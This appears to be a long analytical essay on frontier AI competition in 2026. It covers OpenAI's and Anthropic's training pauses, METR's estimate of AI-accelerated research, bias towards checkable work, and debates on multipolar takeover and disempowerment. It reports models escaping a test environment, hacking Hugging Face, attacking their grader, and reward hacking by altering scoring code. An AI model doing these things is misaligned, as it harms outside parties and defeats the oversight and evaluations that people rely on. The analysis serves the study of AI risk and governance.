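In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company announced new security rules in August and said its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, were still on hold. Smaller runs continued.

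OpenAI kept releasing models. On 3 September it released GPT-6 Astra, which observers called a generational leap. Three days later its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Two days after that, OpenAI announced that a more powerful, unreleased model had solved a famous mathematical problem. Curi and colleagues describe AI leaders as urging governments and rivals to impose a restraint that the leaders feel unable to adopt on their own.

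At a staff meeting around the same time, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the idea of pausing voluntarily alongside rivals. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, notes that the companies might find it hard to agree. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models alone after another failure in September, when one of its research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

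OpenAI used the pause to have teams of AI agents try to break out of their own restricted environments. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed. The agents also found a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with internet access barred, so the second pause lasted less than a month.

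OpenAI later wrote that this pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), a Chinese news report that doesn't say how large the disadvantage was. If the company is right, the September pause is a counterexample to Gao's claim, at least for a stop of a few weeks. But both pauses followed security failures, and a company whose models have just broken into other people's computers also has commercial and legal reasons to stop. The pauses show that OpenAI can stop to fix security problems, but they are weaker evidence that it would stop because the whole field is moving too fast, the situation the July signatories had in mind.

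OpenAI was also short of computing power in September. Siddiqui reports that heavy use of Astra had led it to suspend new subscriptions to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Pausing a training run can free chips for paying customers. There is no evidence that OpenAI paused for this reason, but because of the shortage it may have given up less by pausing than it would have in a month with less demand.

### Anthropic's delay

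Anthropic says it had no such incident to react to, but on 30 November Amodei announced that it had postponed pretraining of its next frontier model from November until at least January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from very large amounts of text and other data. The delay of at least six weeks is meant to give the company time to make its model weights harder to steal and to improve alignment, meaning how reliably a model follows people's intentions and values. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety".

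Anthropic is also transferring more than 100 employees, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models to safety and security work. It had already moved dozens of other technical employees to that work in recent months. Yicai adds that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It also postponed some product launches, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* (2026).

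*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) notes that current models remain on sale as before. Customers will notice no change until the date the delayed model would have been ready. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged that slowing down puts a company at a competitive disadvantage. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission.

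Anthropic's six-week slowdown is the best evidence so far that a frontier company can slow down by choice. Amodei signed the July statement about the pressure not to slow unilaterally, and four months later his company slowed unilaterally. Moving people who build models is also harder to fake than a promise. However, outsiders can't verify what Anthropic would otherwise have done in November, and a late delivery of chips might delay a company by as much as six weeks.

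Restraint by a leading company doesn't contradict the race models either. In the precipice model, when capabilities are public, a leader is more careful the further ahead it is. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, described Anthropic in September as winning the race. If that was still true in November, the delay is roughly what the model predicts. It would be more surprising if a company in second or third place slowed down on its own.

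### How much a fourteen-day wait delays

Anthropic also announced that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Amodei describes this as an experiment and a small first step towards preventing AI systems from building their own successors without human involvement. He would like the law to require every frontier company to wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

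In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds Anthropic's offer of a 14-day wait per model generation hopelessly small. He supposes that six more generations of its model, Claude, separate the start of self-improvement from the point where nobody can stop it, so the waits would total 84 days. He calls even this optimistic, because six generations may be a gross overestimate and the total assumes that research stands still during each wait.

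Dropping that last assumption makes the delay considerably shorter. Researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. If the new model would let them work k times as fast, they still do as much in 14 days as they would have done in 14/k days with the new one, so each wait costs

14 × (1 − 1/k) days

If k is 1.5, each wait delays progress by 4.7 days, and six waits delay it by 28 days. If k is 3, six waits delay it by 56 days. With a 90-day wait and k at 1.5, the total delay over six generations would be 180 days. These values of k are only illustrations, but under the formula, the wait delays progress most when a new model is much better at research than the last one, which is also when a delay would be most valuable.

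Two weeks also give testers a chance to find problems with a model before it helps design the next one, and a serious problem could lead to a much longer stop. The lost time doesn't measure this benefit, which depends on what testers can find in two weeks and whether the company would act on it.

Häggström's main objection is moral. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every opportunity to delay it, whatever competitors do, and he criticises Amodei for not adopting the longer wait unilaterally. He supports SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Scott Alexander, whose essay on Moloch described competitions that nobody can leave safely, has argued against it, while the writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin have defended it in reply. Much of this disagreement is about facts nobody has established, such as whether rivals would take a company's place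 within weeks if it stopped.

### The share price on 30 November

Anthropic announced the delay less than two weeks after its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, following the largest initial public offering on record, at an offer price of $83. The shares opened about 7 per cent higher on 30 November, according to Nolan, and closed 15.86 per cent higher at $106.45, according to 정 (2026), in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*. That was their highest close so far, and the day's rise added about $190 billion to the company's market value.

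Investors clearly did not punish the company that day, but it is much harder to show that they rewarded it for slowing down, because so much else was happening. The shares had fallen below the offer price the week before, so some buyers may have been looking for a bargain. News that Anthropic had found weaknesses in some encryption sent cybersecurity shares up sharply on the same day. Alphabet, Google's parent company and one of Anthropic's main rivals, rose 7.4 per cent.

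The recovery had also started before the announcement. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026) covers the previous trading day. Based on the closing price and the two percentage gains, the shares rose from about $83 to $92 on the Friday and to $106 on the Monday. Nearly two fifths of the two-day rise came before the essay appeared.

To isolate the effect of a piece of news, economists usually estimate how a share normally moves with the market, often from months of earlier prices, and attribute the rest of its movement to the news. Anthropic had only six earlier days of trading, and its shares fell by as much as 12 per cent on the second, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Slide 12% as AI Stock Rout Spreads Across Global Markets* (2026). Investors also treat the company as a stand-in for the whole AI industry, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s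 Post-Debut Stumble Delivers Reality Check for AI Trade* (2026), so its price reflects much besides its own decisions.

If its shares normally move twice as far as the Nasdaq index, the index's 1.45 per cent rise on the Monday would account for about 3 points of the gain and leave 13 unexplained. But on the Friday, when Anthropic had not announced any delay, the index rose 2.31 per cent, and the same assumption leaves more than 6 points unexplained. Because the shares can move that much without such an announcement, we can't reliably say how many of Monday's 13 points were due to the delay.

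Even a perfect estimate would be weak evidence about selection, because a share price is a forecast of profits, while selection depends on which companies later keep their customers, raise money and attract imitators. Anthropic had also just collected tens of billions of dollars from its offering and could pay for six weeks of waiting without investors' approval. A company receives nothing directly when investors trade its existing shares, though a lasting high price makes it easier to pay staff in shares and to raise money later.

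Investors may also have read the delay as a sign that Anthropic felt comfortably ahead. If so, they were rewarding its lead, and the same announcement from a company that was behind might have lowered its share price.

### How rivals and the government responded

OpenAI published its own proposals on the same day in *People must remain in control of the future*. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would change as safety techniques improved, according to Yicai, and a company would have to show that its protections were adequate before crossing each new capability threshold. But Altman and Brockman also consider it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and credit competition with driving progress and preventing a concentration of power.

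Neither Yicai nor Lotz mentions a new OpenAI delay to match Anthropic's. That matters because, in one of Fudenberg and Koh's models, restraint lasts if each company can quickly see that the other has stopped and responds in kind. Anthropic made its decision public, but a rival can't easily check from outside whether a training run has begun. Agreeing on principles is easier, and Karpf notes that Altman and Elon Musk had both responded favourably to Amodei's first essay on pacing in September.

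The US government was less receptive that month. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September that "we can't pause" because China would not. His argument has the same form as the companies' conditional clauses, with countries in place of companies. It would apply even if every American company agreed to slow down, which is one reason the July signatories asked for an international effort.

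### Doubts about the companies' motives

Karpf, who studies political communication, accepts that Amodei's concern is sincere but thinks it comes second to commercial ambition. In September, he observed that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the stock market listing. He argued that the proposals in the first essay all benefited Anthropic, partly because they would require competitors to do testing that Anthropic already does, and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way.

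More broadly, Karpf objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic had offered to let outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access, and Amodei compared them to bank supervisors. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose severe fines. He expects evaluators without that backing to be outmatched or to end up applying for much better-paid jobs at the company they are checking. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron.

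The later delay addresses part of this criticism, since Anthropic accepted some restraint that the law did not require. But it doesn't address the main part, because Anthropic chose how long it would last and will decide for itself in January whether its safety work is good enough to end the delay.

Other critics suspect that going slower is good business. Reed Albergotti's *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (2026) suggests that spending billions on a race for the most capable model may not be the best sales pitch. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, points to a long history of technology companies saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to push for the opposite.

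If the delay cost the company money, it shows that people can resist competitive pressure, but if the motive was to attract customers and investors, the company was only following its incentives. Restraint would be more likely to last if it were profitable, because other companies would then copy it out of self-interest. Supporters of Anthropic therefore can't treat the delay as a financial sacrifice and also treat the share price as proof that caution is profitable.

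### Whether the companies that slowed lose ground

A drive towards speed would penalize companies for slowing down, but it is too early to check for such a penalty. Delaying pretraining can't affect sales until the model would otherwise have been available. After that, one could compare the revenue, users, recruits and test results of companies that slowed down with those of companies that did not. OpenAI and Anthropic are difficult to use in this comparison because they are each other's main rivals and both slowed down within the same few months, so each may have lost less than it would have if the other had continued at full speed.

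Other events will also make the comparison harder to interpret. If OpenAI gained fewer paying subscribers in September, for instance, the reason could be the training pause, alarm over its security failures or its decision to stop selling the Pro plan.

Anthropic's decision in January may be more informative than its announcement in November. Nolan reports that the company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. If a rival had released a better model in the meantime and Anthropic was losing customers, an extension would be strong evidence that the company can resist competition. If it didn't extend the delay, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the safety work had succeeded or the company was no longer willing to wait.

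## When AI systems do the research

Anthropic's 14-day wait is a response to AI models recently starting to do part of the work of building their successors. A researcher can give a question to a coding agent, a model that writes and runs programs by itself, and have it propose changes, test them on small models and report which one scored best. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Newman, Khan and colleagues on a July 2025 expert workshop, describes two views of this automation. Some observers expect it to lead to fully automated research, faster progress and less human understanding and control. Others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

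### More variants, faster copying, fewer refusals

Agents can try far more changes to a training method than people can. Suppose that one in a thousand changes exploits a flaw in the scoring program and raises the score more than any real improvement would. A team that tries 50 changes has about a 5 per cent chance of finding one of these. Agents that try 5,000 have a better than 99 per cent chance, and if the highest score wins automatically, the next round of research will build on the flaw. Trying more changes also makes rare good ideas easier to find, so it becomes much more important that the scoring can distinguish them from exploits.

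Generations also get shorter. In the software example, the version that kept fewer records took about twenty rounds of copying to spread to 90% of teams. At three months a round, that takes five years, which gives people time to notice. If agents finish a round every day, it takes less than three weeks.

In the same example, people could limit the lean version to half the population if one in ten of those about to copy it declined. But if people reviewed only one copy in ten and agents made the rest without question, declining at the same rate would block only one copy in a hundred, and the lean version would level off at about 95 per cent.

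On the other hand, a company could instruct its agents to keep full records, which is easier than persuading a thousand programmers to do so. An automated research team may therefore be easier to redirect than a human one, if somebody notices the drift and wants to stop it.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company now has an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Agents are taking over many of the smaller choices, such as the one about record-keeping in the software example.

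### What METR measured at Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR staff interviewed about fifteen employees, examined internal data, and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

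The main published evidence is an internal index that combines results from many benchmarks, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later speed-up, or that other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

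Much of the evidence for a steady acceleration comes from models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump, at the Mythos model, and otherwise no change in pace.

A faster pace alone doesn't show that AI caused it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration in three of four measures of ability and linked it to reasoning models, which use a method people developed to work through a problem at length before answering. The first reasoning models came out in 2024, within METR's baseline period, so they are a poor explanation for a speed-up that began a year later. But another human invention could have had a similar effect.

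According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the current acceleration in AI R&D. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, but thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this attribution. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. Competition has therefore made it harder for the public to learn how fast AI developers are progressing. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

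### Why Anthropic based its answer on expected progress

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a model meets this threshold if the company observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and if AI is plausibly the reason.

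In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but says those models might already have crossed its early warning threshold.

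In early November, Anthropic wrote in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. Cotra thinks observed progress had already met the threshold. The two positions are closer than they look, because METR's factor of two applies to well-specified tasks, while the threshold concerns overall capability, and the difference between 1.97 and 2 is not meaningful when the confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8.

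Cotra also works out how much faster researchers must be working if AI has doubled the overall pace. Progress comes from more computing power and better algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year. If the total rises from two units to four while computing power still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three. Finding better algorithms takes labour and experiments. If these matter equally and the computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times as much labour. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times, or perhaps ten once the easier discoveries have been made. Anthropic staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times, though such estimates can include work that nobody would have bothered to do without AI.

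If these numbers are roughly right, researchers can now produce ideas much faster than they can get the chips to test them. They will have to reject more ideas after a small preliminary test, so whatever that test measures will have more influence over the direction of research.

### Google's different answer

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though AI was automating some components of the work while people remained involved. These findings are compatible because speeding up one step of a project does little if the other steps take most of the time. If coding takes a fifth of a project and AI makes it ten times as fast, the project still takes 82 per cent as long as before.

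Seven weeks later, however, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in both the quality of the Gemini 4 models and their faster launch schedule (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). Google had released four of the models between 13 October and 18 November. These launches don't contradict the October report, because a company can release four versions of a single advance. His claim that AI was a major factor in their quality is harder to reconcile with that report, unless AI's contribution grew a great deal in a few weeks.

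Google's finding and METR's can both be true, since they concern different companies and cover different things. METR's estimate is for well-specified tasks and relies heavily on a benchmark index, while Google's finding is about research from end to end. If automated research improves benchmark scores more than it improves anything else, such an index will overstate the general speed-up at a company that automates a lot.

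### The pull towards what can be scored

One reason to expect such a bias is that reinforcement learning requires a way to tell whether an attempt succeeded, and a computer can check a proof or a program far more easily than anyone can judge a research plan. The resulting models are best at work that a computer can check, so companies can most easily automate that work next.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that in METR's tests, models remain weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding, although some abilities are still improving exponentially. METR also asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people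 at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

Data on everyday work inside the companies point the same way. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of real research tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time with estimates based on the same models' benchmark scores. The benchmark-based estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Another of Naam's comparisons implies that the internal figures are only about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The method may exaggerate the difference, because employees sometimes ask for things that can't be done. If one task in ten is impossible, a model must complete 89 per cent of the others to reach 80 per cent overall. Naam also had little data from Anthropic, where the reported speed-up is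 largest.

Agents sometimes try to get a high score without doing the task as intended. In 2025 METR found that OpenAI's o3 model exploited flaws in the scoring in about 30 per cent of its attempts at a set of AI research tasks, for example by altering the code that measured running time. On a broader set of software tasks it did so less than 1 per cent of the time. One important difference was that the model could read the scoring program in the research tasks. Amodei (2026) recounts in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they also tried to hack into the "grader" that evaluated them. A company that kept the highest-scoring results without examining them would be selecting for such exploits.

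Automation can change the balance of research even when results are scored honestly. Suppose half of a company's results come from checkable work and half from open-ended work, and automation triples the first without affecting the second. Checkable work then produces three quarters of the results, although nobody has cut open-ended work. Budgets could still shift toward open-ended work, because once checkable work is cheap, good judgement about what to study becomes the scarce resource, and companies may decide to pay more for it.

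### Scientists who use AI

Evidence from other sciences suggests that AI can narrow research even while people choose the topics. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to identify the papers that relied on AI among 41.3 million in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations and became project leaders more than a year earlier. But AI use was associated with a 4.6 per cent smaller range of topics and 22 per cent less engagement between scientists.

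The University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* describes the result as "lonely crowds", in which many papers cite the same popular work but few build on one another. The suggested remedies include rewarding research in areas with little data, because existing AI methods work best where data is plentiful.

The selection argument predicts this combination of a career advantage for individuals and a loss of variety for the group. However, the scientists chose whether to use AI, and those who did may already have been more productive or better funded. Popular subjects with plenty of data may also have attracted both AI use and many researchers. The narrowing of topics is small, and most of the papers predate agents that can run a project themselves. The papers also cover the natural sciences, so the result for AI research could be different.

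### Cheaper safety work, or more of the same

OpenAI argues the opposite in its September post, saying that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher. Agents could also repeat published experiments that no one has time to repeat, or try ideas too unfashionable to justify a researcher's salary. In an early example from OpenAI's autumn security work, its agents found flaws in their own restricted environments that people had missed.

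It is easy to check whether an agent has broken out of a restricted environment, but much harder to judge whether a model has the right values or whether a new test measures anything important. Designing evaluations is also safety work, and METR's staff rejected every evaluation that the models designed. On present evidence, automation helps most with the parts of safety research that resemble ordinary programming.

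The savings also depend on how a project's costs are split between labour and computing. If an idea needs $80,000 of labour and $20,000 of computing, cutting labour costs by 90% reduces the total from $100,000 to $28,000. If it needs $10 million of computing, the same $72,000 saving hardly matters. Automation could therefore revive many neglected ideas on a small scale, while fair tests of them at the frontier would remain expensive.

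One way to tell which effect is stronger is to track how companies divide their agents' computing power among kinds of research. If automation mainly makes research cheaper, the share that goes to replication, unfashionable methods and open-ended safety questions should hold steady or rise as companies automate more. If automation mainly strengthens the preference for work that can be scored, that share should fall, most of all in the teams that rely most on agents, even when their leaders have asked for more of this work. Counting staff would not be enough, because a company could move a hundred people to safety while its agents spent nearly all their time on benchmarks.

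*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) already tracks how much the company's researchers use agents, where they spend their time and how many experiments they run. A company could go further by giving agents to a random half of its teams and asking outsiders who don't know which teams had them to judge the range and value of each team's questions. METR could also keep repeating its evaluation-design test. If its staff begin to find the models' designs useful, the gap was probably temporary. If they still reject every design after models have become ten times better at checkable work, the pull will be much harder to dismiss.

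## Does the ecosystem have drives of its own?

When AI agents take over experiments from researchers, the research process has new participants in the same roles. Andrew Critch, who studies the risks of many interacting AI systems, argues that in some processes such a change makes little difference to the outcome. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) calls a process robust if it continues after a participant is disrupted, and agent-agnostic if it hardly matters which participant performs which step.

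Critch gives the example of a group of people walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one of them, the others keep going and that person catches up. Different people may lead at different times. He adds that it can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member to stay away.

### The production web

Critch's main example is a story in which companies start using software that manages their staff and recommends more profitable decisions. Those that automate less fall behind, so the rest follow. Highly automated companies trade with one another faster than people could, and as a group they eventually become self-sufficient. Goods become so cheap that harm is hard to prove in court. Board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them content. By the time people are certain something is wrong, they depend on the companies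 too much to stop them, and production gradually uses up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need.

Every version ends the same way. In the second, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In the third, some banks automate themselves to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with strict rules have to loosen them or lose importance.

Critch attributes this to competitive pressure to produce. He compares the pressure to a control loop, a mechanism that corrects departures from a course, because a company that slows down loses business to faster ones. He therefore locates the danger in the process, since the pressure remains if one company's AI is corrected or shut down, and another company takes over the role. He wants people to reduce the pressure as well as build better-behaved AI. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who advised Critch on the concept, says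 in an online comment (as tkgilbert) that market structure and roles such as producer and consumer are meant to explain the outcome better than the choices of particular firms.

The stories illustrate the concept, but they are not evidence that any real process is this robust, because Critch wrote them all to end the same way. They also assume that companies quickly adopt whatever is most efficient, while real companies with loyal customers or weak competitors can stay inefficient for years. The restaurant example passes only the replacement test. The walkers all want to eat there, so the walk would end if they changed their minds, but the production web would have to continue even though the people in it wanted it to stop.

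### If each company's AI served its owners

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised a different objection in the comments on Critch's post. If each company's AI does what its shareholders want, he argued, it will still automate, trade with other automated companies and produce as much as it can, because that makes the shareholders rich. But the shareholders own the proceeds and can spend them on whatever they care about. Competition explains why companies produce so much, but not why people stop benefiting. If food or oxygen ran short, AI systems that served people would work to secure a supply. Christiano concluded that the AI systems in the story must already be failing their owners.

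Critch replied that the owners could lose control with their own consent. In one scenario, an automated chief executive at first meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the chief executive to act without holding them. Every board wants the others to stop doing this, but they fail to agree. Critch also treats alignment as a matter of degree, because small failures can accumulate. If each of 10,000 successive decisions preserved 99.99 per cent of what the owners cared about, and nobody corrected the losses, 37 per cent would be left.

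Christiano considers it a textbook case of misalignment when an AI keeps its board happy day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants. This part of the dispute is partly about what "misalignment" means. The more important disagreement is about how much a company loses by continuing to serve human interests.

Christiano thinks the loss is very small. Suppose most investors save 99 per cent of their income and one group saves only 95 per cent because it spends more on human welfare. He estimated that this group's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate, the fall is closer to a third, which makes his case slightly stronger.

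Critch agrees that supporting people would cost little in the long run. He expects the damage earlier, while companies are still automating and those that stop consulting people can grow faster. If careful companies grew at half the rate of the others, they would have grown only 100-fold by the time the others had grown 10,000-fold, and their relative size would have fallen by 99 per cent.

Neither of them measured how much consulting people puts a company at a disadvantage. The disadvantage is probably small for now, because models are still weaker at work that needs judgement, so a company that stopped consulting people would make faster but worse decisions. If models overtake people at judgement too, consulting people will mostly slow a company down, and Critch's worry will become more serious.

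Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, doubted that the competition would continue unchecked. He argued that a few governments control most of the world's economic and military power, and that honest AI advisers would warn them that they were heading for extinction. These governments, he thought, would then have both the motive and the means to force a slowdown. Critch still thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance that a race to the bottom between cultures would end in human extinction this century.

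Christiano's objection is convincing against the story as Critch wrote it, but it applies better to owners than to everyone else. An AI that serves its shareholders perfectly need not benefit someone who owns no shares and whose work nobody needs any more. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) develops this concern, arguing that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well only because they depended on people taking part. As machines replace people, people lose the influence that this dependence gave them, even if every AI system does what its designers intended. Taxes could still share out the wealth, as Christiano pointed out, but governments would have to keep collecting them from companies with growing political power.

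### Competition and the technologies people declined

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later joined Google DeepMind, looked for a similar mechanism in history. His 2015 paper is about technological determinism, the view that technology develops according to its own logic and shapes society more than people's choices do. Many historians reject this view because they find people making decisions wherever they look closely. Dafoe answers that economic and military competition limits which decisions last. A society may decline a useful technology, but if a rival adopts it and grows stronger, the first society eventually has to adopt it too or lose its resources to the rival.

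Dafoe gave his clearest example in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. Japan had firearms in the early 1600s, but its rulers brought gun production under central control and paid gunmakers not to make guns. In 1853 the American naval officer Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon and demanded that Japan open to trade. After 15 years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could about Western industry. Dafoe goes too far in saying that the Japanese lost the technology, since villagers kept many guns for hunting and for driving animals off their crops. But foreign military power clearly forced Japan's rulers to change course.

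Dafoe's mechanism needs three conditions:

1. The technology makes those who adopt it richer or militarily stronger than those who decline it.
2. Competition is intense enough for the stronger group to take resources from the weaker one or force it to change.
3. The period is long enough for this to happen.

The third condition helps explain why historians disagree. Those who study particular decisions tend to find that people had a choice, while those who study whole centuries tend to find that people were constrained. The training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 lasted weeks or months, which is too short to be much of a test of Dafoe's theory.

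Competition can also shape behavior without eliminating anyone, because people anticipate it. Aircraft designers test wings in wind tunnels instead of waiting for planes to crash, and company leaders can drop a plan they expect to fail in the market. Dafoe concedes that this makes his theory harder to test. If people act on a fear of falling behind, an ideology of competition could explain their behavior equally well.

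*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) collects cases that seem to count against determinism. US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Geneticists paused some early experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, then agreed on rules for the rest. Hardly any country pursues genetic modification of people, although countries have no explicit agreement to avoid it and Grace thinks it would make them more competitive. Chinese authorities imprisoned a scientist who had edited the genes of babies. Grace concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people commonly think.

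Nuclear power is one of the better-documented cases. *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a list from AI Impacts, the research group where Grace works, dates resistance to nuclear power from 1964, when opponents stopped a plant in California. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, and Germany decided in 2011 to close its plants. Korzekwa's *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (2023) reports that safety regulation made American plants ten times as expensive to build, and that replacing coal with nuclear power could save the United States tens of billions of dollars a year.

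$30 billion a year is a lot of money, but it falls far short of Dafoe's first two conditions. It is a tenth of one per cent of an economy of about $30 trillion, roughly the size of America's. Even if going without nuclear power slowed growth by a tenth of a percentage point every year, a much heavier loss, the country would be only about 5 per cent poorer after fifty years. That would not be enough for a rival to conquer or ruin it. A country without reactors can also buy electricity from its neighbours, as Italy does from France.

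Restraint then made nuclear power less attractive. Until about 1970, each doubling of nuclear capacity cut the cost of building more by a steady proportion. Regulation and public opposition then reduced the number of new plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply. This is Arthur's model in reverse, starting from an early setback instead of an early lead.

Nuclear weapons are a harder test because they offer a much larger military advantage. Several rival powers built them, as Dafoe would expect. But many countries that could have built them did not, partly because they could rely on a treaty or a powerful ally. So even a strong competitive advantage doesn't force a country to adopt a technology if it can get enough protection another way.

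These cases show that competition has limits, but they don't refute Dafoe, who doesn't claim that every profitable technology spreads. Korzekwa's biggest doubt about the cases is how strongly any company or government was tempted, since much of the benefit would have gone to the public.

AI comes closer to meeting Dafoe's conditions than nuclear power did. It has military uses, and companies can keep much of the money it earns. But as Grace points out, nobody gains from building a system that will probably destroy its maker along with everyone else. Competition would give developers no reason to build a system they knew was that dangerous. The difficult cases are systems whose danger is uncertain or whose harms fall mostly on other people.

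### Many companies wanting the same things

The AI research ecosystem keeps gathering computing power, capital, skilled people and political influence, and parts of it resist legal limits. This resembles the drives Omohundro described, but his reasoning also suggests a simpler explanation. Chips, money and engineers are useful to almost any AI company, whatever its goals. If fifty companies pursue them separately, the totals rise even if the ecosystem has no drives of its own.

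Competition between companies is also evidence against a single drive. When two companies bid for the same engineer, the salary goes up but the field doesn't gain an engineer. A single agent gathering talent would have no reason to bid against itself. The industry also doesn't resist limits as a bloc, since Amodei has asked for a law that would make every frontier company wait before using its newest models for research.

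Even so, a list of what each company wants would leave out how their choices affect one another. Suppose factories can make a million AI chips this year and one company cancels its order for 100,000. If its rivals are short of chips, they will buy those 100,000, and the field will end the year with just as much computing power, though nobody intended to offset the cancellation. This explanation concerns the system rather than any one company, but the system is an ordinary market with no goals. The effect wouldn't last if demand stayed low, because chip makers would build fewer factories and total computing power would eventually fall.

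A similar explanation covers research that moves abroad after a government restricts it. Each company may just be looking for the most convenient place to work, even though the move resembles Flint's robot getting the ball past a barrier. If companies regularly gave up profits to help the field grow, without any agreement or expected return, that would be better evidence that the field as a whole has a drive.

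### Why a company may be an agent and the field is not

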